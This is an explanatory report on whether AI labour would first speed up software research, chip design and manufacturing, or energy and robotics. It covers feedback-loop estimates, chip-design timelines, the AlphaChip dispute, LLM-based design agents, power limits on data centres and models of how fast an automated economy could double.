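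Energy sets the limit on chip production. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when Davidson and colleagues wrote. They suppose that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these increases multiply to 300,000, a little over five orders of magnitude. Collecting all the sun's energy would add nine more. The estimate for Earth assumes a world largely covered in solar panels, so it is little help in predicting the next decade.

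These limits affect the order of uses less than their size suggests. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. If *r* stayed at 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, 40 doublings would take more than 30,000 years. Owners would move their AI labour elsewhere because software progress had slowed, while almost all of the theoretical room for improvement remained.

### From software to chips to factories

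Forethought describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives the chance of acceleration for each loop by itself, without accounting for regulation or other human obstacles.

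| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main time lag | Chance of acceleration | Room left, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training a new model: months | about 50% | about 12 |
| Chip technology | Research at firms such as Nvidia and TSMC | Adapting factories and making the new chips: many months | about 65% | about 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Building a factory: years | about 80% | about 5 |

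Forethought expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table, partly because of the time lags and partly because some of the work is easier for AI to learn. Much of the knowledge in chip research is held at other firms, where experienced specialists pass it on to apprentices, so AI companies have less to train on than they do for their own research. The tasks are also more varied, and a computer can't fully check the results, because engineers have to test new materials and processes physically. Chip production comes last because it needs robots that can do many kinds of manual work, and robotics has progressed slowly.

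In this account, the loops that start later are most likely to accelerate. If robots can build robots and everything else a factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much, whereas twice as many software researchers may not double the efficiency of software. An owner who moves labour from software to chips may therefore give up quick but fading gains for slower ones that last longer.

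The earlier loops keep running when the later ones begin, and they reinforce one another. In Forethought's model, their *r* values add up. If software has an *r* of 0.7 and chip technology has an *r* of 0.5, neither would accelerate alone, but their combined *r* of 1.2 would be enough for acceleration. For this reason Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. The sum could still be low if all the *r* values are low for the same reason, for example because extra intelligence helps little with research.

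### What would change the order

If AI labour leaves software research sooner than Shulman expected, the most likely reason is an early shortage of compute for experiments. Soon after AI reached human level, companies would then be in the position of the example company that gains 4 per cent from doubling its researchers and 91 per cent from doubling its compute. AI labour would go to whatever supplied more computing power. That could be chip design or ordinary paid work, since a company can spend revenue on renting chips at once but would wait months for a new design.

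Long lags are also a reason to start early. If a company expects software progress to slow in a year, and a new chip takes a year to reach its data centres, it has to put AI labour on chip design now, while software still has the higher return. So even a company that agrees with Forethought about which gains will arrive first might work on both at the same time.

Companies that trail the leaders have less need to explore for themselves, because they can learn which methods work from published papers, rumours and the leaders' models. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found that MiniMax spent a higher share on final training runs, but Z.ai did not. If copying takes few resources, a follower could leave much of the software research to others and put its AI labour into chips or paid work from the start.

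Labour could also move back to software later. New chips let a company run more and larger experiments, which makes the AI researchers who design those experiments more valuable. If chips arrive in large batches, labour may shift back and forth several times, toward software after each batch and toward chips as compute becomes scarce again.

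## Chip design and semiconductor research

An AI company whose experiments are held back by a shortage of computing power can gain more from better chips than from more AI researchers. But it benefits only once the new chips are running in a data centre. AI labour could shorten most of the design work, but much less of the manufacturing.

### From architecture to installation

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a new chip usually costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months to bring to tape-out, when the design company sends the finished layout to the factory. *What is ASIC Design?*, a guide from the chip-design software maker Synopsys, gives several months to over a year for chips built for one purpose.

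Architects first decide how much memory and how many arithmetic units the chip will have, and how data will move between them. Engineers then write the logic in a hardware description language, specifying what each part does at every clock tick. Other engineers verify this description by simulating millions of cases and proving some properties mathematically. Software turns the description into logic gates, and layout engineers use more software to place the gates and wire them together. All of this happens on computers, and *How a chip is designed*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, remarks that one can almost forget the subject is hardware.

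Verification takes up to 70 per cent of the effort in chip design, according to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026). Chip companies check so carefully because they can't correct a mistake in the circuits with a software update. They usually need new masks, the stencils used to print the circuits, and a full set for TSMC's N2 process costs an estimated $30 million or more.

The table combines these figures with manufacturing times. The manufacturing times come from Wong and colleagues, except those for packaging and final testing, which come from Silicon Forward's *Semiconductor Chip Manufacturing*, an unsigned web guide and a weaker source.

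| Stage | Usual duration | What AI labour could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic, verification and layout | 18–36 months in all | Almost everything except the running time of simulations |
| Making the first chips | 8–12 weeks | Very little, though a company can pay for priority |
| Testing and correcting them | Months for each new version | The search for faults, and the number of versions |
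| Making wafers for sale | 3–4 months | Very little |
| Packaging and final testing | 7–10 weeks | Very little |
| Installation in a data centre | Weeks to three months | Planning |

Some chip tests take a fixed time no matter how many engineers are available. In one, chips run at high temperature, typically for 72 to 168 hours, to expose those that would fail early.

Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design. The first chips arrive two and a half months later, and engineers spend another month finding faults. Manufacturing, packaging and installing the corrected chips takes about six and a half more months, which brings the total to about 34. If AI labour cuts the design work to one month, the project still takes about 11 months, so a 24-fold speedup in design makes the whole project only about three times faster.

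If the first version were good enough to sell, the total would fall to seven and a half months. This is closer to Shulman's estimate that a finished design yields its first chips in a few months. The first version rarely goes into production now, so AI could save a lot of time by catching more mistakes before tape-out.

### Designs, processes and equipment

The quickest way to get better chips is to improve the designs that existing factories make, as Nvidia's engineers do. Forethought notes that a factory can often start making a new design without delay. But a design can use only the transistors and wiring that the factory's manufacturing process provides.

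Better manufacturing processes give chip designers smaller or more efficient transistors. Companies such as TSMC and Intel develop these processes partly in software, which can simulate each step and predict how the resulting transistor will behave. Engineers still have to make test wafers to check the predictions. Intel gave early customers a preliminary description of its 18A process in September 2022 and the final one in July 2024. It launched its own first 18A processors in January 2026, 40 months after the preliminary description.

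Improving factory equipment usually takes even longer. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. If AI labour finds a way to improve these machines, ASML still has to build the new model, and chipmakers have to install it in their factories.

Chip design and process work overlap. Apple, Nvidia and AMD have departments that work with TSMC to develop their own versions of the standard circuit blocks. Wong and colleagues report that these custom versions can improve a combined measure of performance, power and area by as much as 15 per cent. But TSMC does not disclose its manufacturing recipe even to its closest customers. An AI company could use its AI labour for chip design with the information that customers get, but it would need a much closer partnership to work on processes.

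### A million chip designers

Shulman's example of AI labour in hardware is Nvidia, which designs chips and sends instructions to TSMC to make them. He told Patel that if AI replaced the 10,000 or more people who do Nvidia's design work with the equivalent of a million, the company would "pretty quickly" get the improvements that TSMC's existing processes allow. He thought this was less important for an intelligence explosion than better software.

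The increase in labour would be very large. Ten thousand people working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of research, which a million AI workers could match in about five weeks.

They could not learn from real chips that quickly. A team that waits for each result before starting the next version can complete four to six rounds a year, because the first chips arrive 8 to 12 weeks after tape-out. It could test many designs in each round, but the masks alone for 100 designs on TSMC's N2 process would cost more than $3 billion. The million designers would therefore rely mostly on simulation, which also needs computing power. One full set of tests for a complex chip can take thousands of processor-hours. The limits on parallel work that Trammell describes for AI research would also apply here.

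The extra labour would be most useful where designers already know what they want to try but lack the time. For example, they could adapt more of a chip's circuits to its purpose or test more combinations of memory and arithmetic units. Eventually they would find most of the improvements that the existing manufacturing process permits, and further gains would have to come from better manufacturing technology at TSMC and ASML.

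### AlphaChip and the dispute over its results

Google's AlphaChip is the best-known attempt to automate part of chip design with AI. It handles macro placement, deciding where a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays, go. Poor placement makes the wires longer, which can slow the chip and waste power. AlphaChip places the blocks one at a time and is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on a quick estimate of wire length and crowding.

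Google's researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce chip layouts as good as or better than those of human experts. *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics by AlphaChip's developers, lists 10 AlphaChip layouts used in the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, and 15 in the TPU v5p. Google has said that AlphaChip saves thousands of hours of human work on each generation of these chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*.

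Other researchers doubted that Google's AI layout method beat older methods. A study inside Google found that simulated annealing did better. This 1980s technique makes random changes to a layout and keeps mostly those that improve it. Google declined to publish the study, saying the data did not support the conclusions. In September 2023 *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims, as Retraction Watch's *Nature flags doubts over Google AI study, pulls commentary* (2023) reported. The journal also withdrew a favourable commentary by Andrew Kahng of the University of California, San Diego. It later removed the warning and published an addendum with more details of the method from Google's researchers.

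Kahng and his colleagues tested AlphaChip themselves, but Google's researchers objected that the test left out pre-training on earlier chips, used too little computing power, stopped some training runs too soon and relied on outdated chip technology. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023, revised in late 2025), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues repeated the test with changes to meet each objection. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, about ten times as many processes to collect training data, twice the recommended number of training rounds, and newer chip technology alongside the old.

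The table gives their results for one of the larger test chips, a processor with four cores and 220 large blocks. The first two columns compare these results with those of a commercial program from Cadence.

| Method | Wire length | Power | Computing used, in processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 43% longer | 3.2% higher | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 25% longer | 1.9% higher | 896 |
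| Human experts | 12% longer | 0.9% higher | Under 12 hours of work |
| Commercial program | — | — | 2.6 |

This version of the chip uses old 45-nanometre technology, but the commercial program also did much better than AlphaChip on a modern 12-nanometre version, using 34 per cent less wire. AlphaChip did meet timing targets better than simulated annealing in six of nine cases. On the two larger chips, human experts beat it in five of six cases.

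Kahng is a party to the dispute, though his team has published its data and programs so others can check them. Google has not released everything needed to repeat the original experiment. The test chips were public designs rather than parts of a TPU, and AlphaChip may do better on chips that resemble those it learned from. Google's use of the layouts shows they are good enough for a commercial product, but not that another method would have done worse.

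The result is weak evidence about AI labour in general, because AlphaChip is a specialised program for one step of the work. Human-level AI could use Cadence's program, as human engineers do. There also seems to be little to gain from this step, since the worst layout in the table used only about 3 per cent more power than the best.

### Design agents since AlphaChip

Newer systems use language models to write and test designs. The company Verkor gave its agent a 219-word description of a simple processor, and the agent produced a finished layout in 12 hours. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) compares the processor's speed with that of a 2011 Intel Celeron. The processor would fit in a square 0.07 millimetres wide. Public designs for similar processors exist, so the model may have learned from them in training, although Verkor's team rejects this explanation.

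On 24 March 2026, Google announced TurboQuant, a method of compressing the working memory that a language model uses while it writes. Verkor then asked a newer version of its agent to design a circuit that would run the method. The agent took about 80 hours to produce a design with 5,129 arithmetic units, which Krishna and colleagues had published by 7 May. This result is harder to explain as copying than the team's previous one, because they knew of no earlier hardware for TurboQuant.

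The agent chose the architecture, wrote the logic and tests, and fitted the design to an FPGA, a type of chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. During testing it found that one of its circuits calculated exponentials inaccurately, and it replaced the formula. People still set the main requirements, including the target chip, the clock speed and the software that the circuit had to work with. Verkor did not have the design manufactured as a dedicated chip. Computing power limited verification, the stage that takes the most effort in ordinary chip design. Because there were too few simulation servers, the team ran the full-system test on texts of only 64 tokens, although it would have liked to try 32,000.

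In another test, the agent designed a circuit for adding and subtracting numbers and checked it against 918,000 examples. The circuit reached a higher clock speed than a commercial equivalent but used slightly more logic. These are the developer's own results, and the designs are tiny compared with a leading AI chip such as AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors.

Analogue circuits, which handle continuous signals, are another test of such agents. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) describes a team of agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. One kind of agent simulates competing circuits alongside a known reference, another must approve the chosen design, and a third checks the records but cannot change them. Chip design is expensive because mistakes are costly to fix after manufacture, and this division of labour addresses that problem.

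The three leading makers of chip-design software now sell agents too. Synopsys claims that its new agent produces verified logic up to 50 times faster, which is a vendor's best case (Burke, 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). Even if that speedup applied to all verification, and verification were 70 per cent of the work, the remaining 30 per cent would limit the overall speedup to about threefold.

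AI companies that design their own chips can use AI design tools without waiting for Nvidia. Google can put an improvement into its next TPU and then train its models on that chip. It has done this with AlphaChip's layouts and planned to do so with AlphaEvolve's arithmetic circuit. Other companies benefit only if they rent Google's chips. Google still has to wait for TSMC to manufacture them.

### Why hardware research has paid so well

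Shulman's estimate of four or five doublings of chip performance for each doubling of research comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Bloom and colleagues compare progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. Shulman told Patel that the computing power a dollar buys rose about a million-fold over the period they studied, while research effort rose 18-fold. A million-fold rise is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold rise is about 4.2, so each doubling of effort brought about 4.8 doublings of performance.

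Economists often cite these figures as evidence of diminishing returns, because the industry needed 18 times as much research to keep up the same pace. Shulman drew the opposite conclusion for a world in which AI does the research, because a million-fold gain in computing would provide roughly a million times as many researchers, far more than the 18-fold increase required.

The historical return probably overstates the return to AI labour. Forethought points out that it compares performance with all the inputs to hardware research, including laboratories and test wafers. AI would multiply only the thinking that goes into that research. The return also depends on how performance is measured. In the same interview, Patel quoted the study's figures as annual growth of 35 per cent in the number of transistors on a given area and 7 per cent in the number of researchers, but more transistors do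 not always mean proportionately more computing per dollar.

Chip design has also become harder. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year, while designers' productivity grows by 20 per cent. The effort needed rises by a quarter each year (1.5/1.2) and doubles about every three years. Shulman cited an estimate that hardware efficiency doubles in about two years. At these rates, efficiency doubles only about 1.5 times for each doubling of design effort. The comparison is rough, because manufacturing processes and equipment also contribute to the gains and staff numbers have not kept up with the need. Shulman thought the return had fallen less than people might expect, since growth in research effort had slowed along with progress.

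Physical limits will eventually lower the return on chip research. According to the study of limits by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, the current kind of chip could become roughly 100 times more energy-efficient (between six and seven doublings). If efficiency still doubled five times for each doubling of total research effort, the industry could reach that limit after only about one and a half times as much further research as it has done so far. With huge amounts of AI labour, the return would therefore soon fall, unless researchers found a new kind of computer.

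### How much automation would make growth explode

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put the historical return into a model of the whole economy. They ask how much research AI has to do before growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. Progress in one field can speed up research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. The condition for an explosion is:

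*r*<sub>S</sub>*f*<sub>S</sub> + *r*<sub>H</sub>*f*<sub>H</sub> + *r*<sub>A</sub>*f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>Y</sub> > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy, and each *r* is the return to research there:

- *f*<sub>S</sub> is the share in AI software research.
- *f*<sub>H</sub> is the share in hardware research, which includes chip designs, processes and equipment.
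- *f*<sub>A</sub> is the share in research on all other technology.
- *f*<sub>Y</sub> is the share in the production of goods and services.

With returns estimated from past data, the condition becomes:

*f*<sub>S</sub> + 5*f*<sub>H</sub> + 0.53*f*<sub>A</sub> + *f*<sub>Y</sub> > 1

Following a 1 per cent increase in AI labour shows where the terms come from. If AI does half of software research, the increase adds 0.5 per cent to the research effort and, with an *r* of 1, makes software 0.5 per cent more efficient. If AI also does 5 per cent of hardware research, chips improve by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent. Together, these gains add 0.75 per cent to AI labour, which then adds another 0.56 per cent, and so on. The additions shrink each round, and the total increase, including the initial 1 per cent, is 4 per cent. If AI did 20 per cent of hardware research instead, the first round would add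 1.5 per cent, and each later round would be larger than the one before.

The other two terms, better general technology and automated production, both raise output, and people spend part of the increase on more chips and research.

If AI automates only software research, it has to do about 100 per cent of the tasks to reach the threshold. If it automates only hardware research, 20 per cent is enough, and if it automates the same share of both, 17 per cent is enough. One more percentage point of automation in hardware research contributes as much towards the threshold as five points in software research, which is why Davidson and colleagues call hardware the dominant lever.

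This conclusion depends almost entirely on the hardware return of 5. The table shows the thresholds for lower returns, assuming no automation in the rest of the economy.

| Return to hardware research | Share needed in hardware alone | Equal share needed in software and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

The figures on chip complexity suggest a hardware return of 1.5. At that value, hardware research still has a stronger effect than software research, but AI would have to do two-thirds of hardware research before hardware alone caused an explosion. The software return of 1 is also uncertain, as other estimates range from 0.4 to 3.6.

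Crossing the threshold does not make growth fast immediately. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else. The sum is then about 1.33, well above the threshold, and within six years the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite in the equations. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not prevent this outcome if AI learns the remaining tasks quickly enough. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts are slower, which shows how much the outcome depends on the speed of that learning.

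### Whether the model contradicts Shulman

In the model, hardware progress has a larger effect on growth than software progress, but Shulman expects AI labour to go to software first. Both can be right, because Shulman's claim is about which gains arrive first, while the model's condition for growth to eventually explode includes no time lags. Under that condition, an improvement to existing software counts the same as a machine ASML has yet to build, if both raise efficiency by the same amount.

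The model's *f* is the share of tasks that AI can take over, while Shulman is asking where an owner should put the next thousand AI workers. If AI can do only a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, assigning more copies to that tenth does not raise *f*. The model might give someone who trains AI systems a reason to teach them more about semiconductor research, but it does not show that an owner should move existing AI workers there today.

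How soon better chips would overtake better software depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Suppose that the same amount of AI labour could either double the efficiency of all software or produce a chip four times as good as the one factories would otherwise have made. The software would double capacity almost immediately. The new chips would do the same once they made up a third of the stock, because two-thirds of the chips would then do the old amount of work and a third would do four times as much. Reaching that share would take about five months from the first deliveries if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, but more than four years if it grew by 10 per cent a year.

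Even with fast growth, the first chips would be delivered about seven and a half months after the start of a design that took one month and needed no corrections. The software improvement would therefore provide more capacity than the chips for about a year, after which the chips would provide more. If engineers had to correct the design once, software would stay ahead for another three and a half months. If existing processes allowed only a twofold improvement, the chips would never quite provide as much capacity as the software improvement.

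Five doublings would make the new chips 32 times as good. At the faster rate of growth, they would overtake the software within two weeks of the first deliveries. But at the recent pace of hardware progress, five doublings take about ten years and require several new manufacturing processes, which a million designers working for Nvidia could not develop by themselves. Much of the high return in the model therefore depends on research at companies such as TSMC and ASML, where the time lags are longest.

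## Energy and industrial technology

If a company has more AI chips than its data centres can power, buying more of the same kind does not help. AI labour may then be more useful for finding extra electricity than for designing chips.

### Power as a limit on compute

Electricity is a small but growing part of the cost of running AI chips. Shulman told Patel in 2023 that its share had passed 1 per cent and was moving towards 10 per cent. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives more recent figures in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026). A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and networking, and draws about 12 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity for the server costs about $42,000, or 9 per cent of the combined cost.

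Electricity's share of the total cost would rise if servers got cheaper. Shulman thought that once chip technology stopped improving, manufacturers might cut the cost of chips about tenfold, because they could spread their research costs over very long production runs. Energy costs would not fall in the same way. In Binder's example, electricity would make up half the total if everything else cost a tenth as much.

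The difficulty for companies that want more power is getting enough of it to the right place in time. High prices alone would not stop them. A chip that does work worth $100 an hour, as in Shulman's estimate, uses about 12 cents' worth of electricity an hour. Its owner could pay a hundred times as much for power and still keep most of the earnings.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. That was 1.7 per cent of the 28,600 terawatt-hours the world used, a total from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent during the year. In April 2026 the agency expected all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. Its November outlook puts the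 figure at roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

A data centre takes two or three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation takes roughly twice as long, according to *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026), a second-hand summary of the November outlook. The 93 large AI data centres now under construction will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. At Binder's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 33 million chips. In several large markets, announced data centres would need more power than the whole local system supplies at its peak.

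Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait by generating power from natural gas on site. The IEA calculates that they must overbuild generating capacity by 30 to 70 per cent, because the supply must be reliable and AI servers' demand varies sharply. Gas turbines are scarce after orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. About a fifth of these on-site projects have started clearing land or building. The IEA also expects the memory used in AI chips to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027, so some data centres may have power before they have enough chips.

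### Getting more from existing equipment

Some energy research improves equipment already in use. Better software for a grid, power station or cooling system can help as soon as an operator installs it. This makes it a disembodied improvement, like better AI software. A new solar farm or reactor is an embodied improvement because someone has to build it.

AI software research is one way to save power. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, through better software and chips. If a data centre's power supply is fixed, halving the energy needed for each task has the same effect as doubling the supply. In one small measured example, AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. Total consumption is still rising, partly because newer uses such as video generation and long agent tasks can take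 hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

Data centres could also connect to the grid sooner if they used it more flexibly. A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so it has spare capacity at most other times. A data centre that agrees to cut its use at the peak may not have to wait for a new line, and the IEA recommends that grid operators offer faster connections in exchange. AI labour could write the software that pauses training runs during peaks, moves work to other sites or switches to batteries.

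Outside data centres, monitoring software can warn of failing transformers and help operators send more power through existing lines. The IEA estimates that AI could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in energy-intensive industries. It also estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use. When the agency surveyed energy companies, a lack of digital skills was the largest obstacle to using AI. Human-level AI would supply those skills, but missing sensors and data that companies keep private would still be obstacles.

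### Building a solar plant

New construction has so far produced much larger results than better operation. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026) reports that in 2025 solar power contributed more than any other source to growth in the world's energy supply for the first time. Builders and panel factories achieved this with little help from AI. Battery storage is growing too. A data centre operator recently agreed to buy the largest battery project ever, with four times the energy capacity of the previous record.

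Other energy sources would take longer to expand than solar. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder notes that nuclear fission needs large plants that take a long time to build. Fusion plants would probably take even longer, and nobody has built a commercial one. Geothermal developers have to drill wells before they can be sure how much heat a site will yield. Solar farms, by contrast, consist of many identical parts, so a builder can start using one section while working on the next.

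The table follows a new type of solar panel from its design to a working plant. The usual time for a factory comes from Binder. The time for a power plant comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and excludes permit delays.

| Step | Usual time | What more thinking can shorten | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the panel | Varies | Choosing materials, simulating cells, analysing tests | Making test cells and seeing how they age |
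| Building a panel factory | 1–2 years | Layout, ordering, planning the crews' work | Construction and machine deliveries |
| Producing materials | About a week to refine copper | Scheduling and transport | Mining, smelting and refining |
| Permits and grid connection | Up to 4–6 years if the plant needs a new line | Applications and engineering studies | Officials, local consent and construction of the line |
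| Building the plant | 1–3 years | Planning and finding mistakes early | Crews, equipment and setting concrete |
| Testing | Varies | Finding faults | Daylight and the grid operator's checks |

More thinking shortens the step in the first row most, and part of every other step. But designing a better panel does not by itself shorten the wait for a power line. Some physical steps could go much faster than usual. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish many factories in three to six months.

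Binder also asks how fast solar power could grow if builders had decades of engineering progress and plenty of robots. He starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy used to build it. Today's large solar plants take about a year. Binder's design has panels that last one year instead of 25, batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. Building it takes 0.90 megajoules per watt of average output, and one watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 10.4 days. When he includes production delays and the energy used to build the factories, the system can double in 16 days at best.

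This calculation shows that physics allows solar power to grow far faster than it does now. It is a poor guide to the first years of human-level AI, because the design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale and far more robots than exist.

### Cheaper energy and experience curves

Technologies usually get cheaper as manufacturers produce more of them. An experience curve shows how many times cumulative production has to double before the cost halves. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), using figures from a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues, reports that this takes 2 to 10 doublings in energy industries, compared with 1 to 2.5 in hardware industries.

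If halving the cost takes *n* doublings of capacity, each doubling multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−1/*n*</sup>. In energy, each doubling cuts the cost by between 7 and 29 per cent. Solar panels are near the fast end of the range. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, their price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price halved with every 2.2 doublings of capacity.

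Even if AI helped manufacturers double cumulative production every year, energy costs would take 2 to 10 years to halve at these rates. AI labour might speed this up, because simulation could replace part of what manufacturers learn from experience. An experience curve can't show how large that part is, because production, research and time all increased together.

Cheaper electricity would not add much to AI labour in the short run, either. In Binder's server example, halving the price of electricity would cut the total cost by less than 5 per cent. An owner of AI labour would gain more from getting power a year earlier, even at double the price. So in the first few years, AI engineers would have more reason to speed up construction of ordinary solar farms, batteries and power lines than to search for cheaper energy.

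### Research with the same laboratories

In the longer run, AI labour could also invent new energy and industrial technologies. Investors seem to expect this, since venture capital for AI in industrial innovation almost doubled in 2025, according to the IEA. How quickly the inventions arrive depends on how much researchers can do with existing laboratories and test plants.

MacAskill and Moorhouse model the speed of technological progress, at a given level of technology, as (*C*<sup>0.7</sup>*P*<sup>0.3</sup>)<sup>0.75</sup>, where *C* is thinking and *P* is everything physical, including equipment and manual work. The exponent 0.7 reflects the share of American research spending that goes on labour, and 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If *P* stays the same, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times as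 much if research needed nothing physical.

An 80-fold increase is small compared with the amount of AI labour that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, so they think it more likely than not that AI would bring a century's worth of technological progress within ten years. However, their formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and physical inputs, which means that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. If the elasticity were 0.5, with the same weights, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress only about two and a half times until laboratories expanded.

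MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that equipment could matter less than it does now because AI systems could reanalyse old data, simulate new materials and do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments. These methods should help more with finding a promising battery material than with proving that the battery still works after thousands of charges. The evidence does not show which of these kinds of work would limit energy research.

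### How soon a robot pays for itself

Power plants and factories need physical labour, which robots could eventually do. Estimates of how quickly robots could multiply often start with how long a robot takes to earn back its price. The table compares three such estimates, including one from Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). All three assume that AI can control a robot as well as a person controls a body.

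| Estimate | Price of the robot | Value of its work per year | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | $30,000 | $263,000, at $30 an hour around the clock | 6 weeks |
| Forethought | $100,000 | $240,000, or six times a manual worker's wage | 5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | $100,000 | $225,000, after running costs | Under 6 months |

Most of the difference comes from the price of the robot. Binder uses a price that manufacturers might reach if they made robots in the same numbers as cars, while the others use prices closer to today's.

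Even if a robot pays for itself in five months, the number of robots may take longer to double. The price of a robot includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner expects to use the factory for about ten years. To double the number of robots in one year, manufacturers would need to build many new factories and recover their cost within that year, which could raise the factory cost of each robot tenfold. Building the factories in a few weeks, if possible at all, would cost even more.

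Forethought finds that these extra costs stop mattering much at a doubling time of about two years. Cheap AI labour could halve the cost of making a robot, which brings the estimate down to about one year or less. Shulman made a similar correction for factory costs in 2023 but expected larger savings from scale and better management. He thought the doubling time would start below a year and fall to months.

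Forethought puts more weight on a second method, which compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing produces about $2.6 of value a year from every $5.4 of physical capital. If it produced only more factories and machines, its capital would double in 5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years. Construction delays would lengthen the doubling time, but automated factories could run all night, and better AI management might raise output two to four times. Forethought again estimates a doubling time of roughly one year or less.

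These estimates assume that robots already do all physical work. For the real world, Forethought concludes more cautiously that the number of robots would at first take a few years to double. The most recent doubling worldwide took six years. Growth could then speed up. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before manufacturers learn to produce robots twice as quickly.

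### Binder's model of an automated economy

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder extends the comparison of output and capital to a whole economy. He uses the American government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. For example, they show how much electricity and ore an aluminium smelter uses, and how much aluminium an aircraft maker buys. Related tables record each industry's machines and buildings. Binder assumes that robots and computers replace all human work.

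He then calculates the fastest rate at which this economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method. For an economy with one industry, the maximum growth rate is:

*g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *b*

Here *a* is the output used up as materials for each unit produced, *d* is the output needed to replace worn-out equipment, and *b* is the equipment needed to produce one unit a year. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *d* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.7. The industry then has half its output left to build new equipment, so it grows at 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 a year and doubles in just under a year. Binder makes the same calculation for hundreds of industries together and finds the mix of products that grows fastest. That mix contains much more machinery and metal, and far fewer consumer goods, than today's economy.

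Binder's results for different assumptions are as follows.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories keep their present hours | 15 months |
| Factories run almost around the clock | 11 months |
| The same, with delays in building and transport | 12 months |
| Only half of output goes into growth | 20 months |
| The economy replaces fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power | Nearer two years than one |
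| Producers change their methods to suit cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

Robots and AI chips have little effect on these figures. Even if they cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, they would be a small part of what the economy produces.

The estimates by Binder and Forethought are not independent evidence for a doubling time of about one year. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting that it compare factory output with capital, and Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, commented on Binder's series.

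Today's economy could not grow this fast immediately, because it makes too little of the equipment that factories need. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026) models the shift from the present mix of products to the fastest-growing mix, without letting consumption fall. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, since both start small. Energy takes much longer, because it is already a large part of the economy and new power plants need a lot of capital. The table shows how many years utilities take to reach each level of output.

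| Output compared with today | Present factory hours, no delays | Around the clock, no delays | Around the clock, half-year delays, half of output saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
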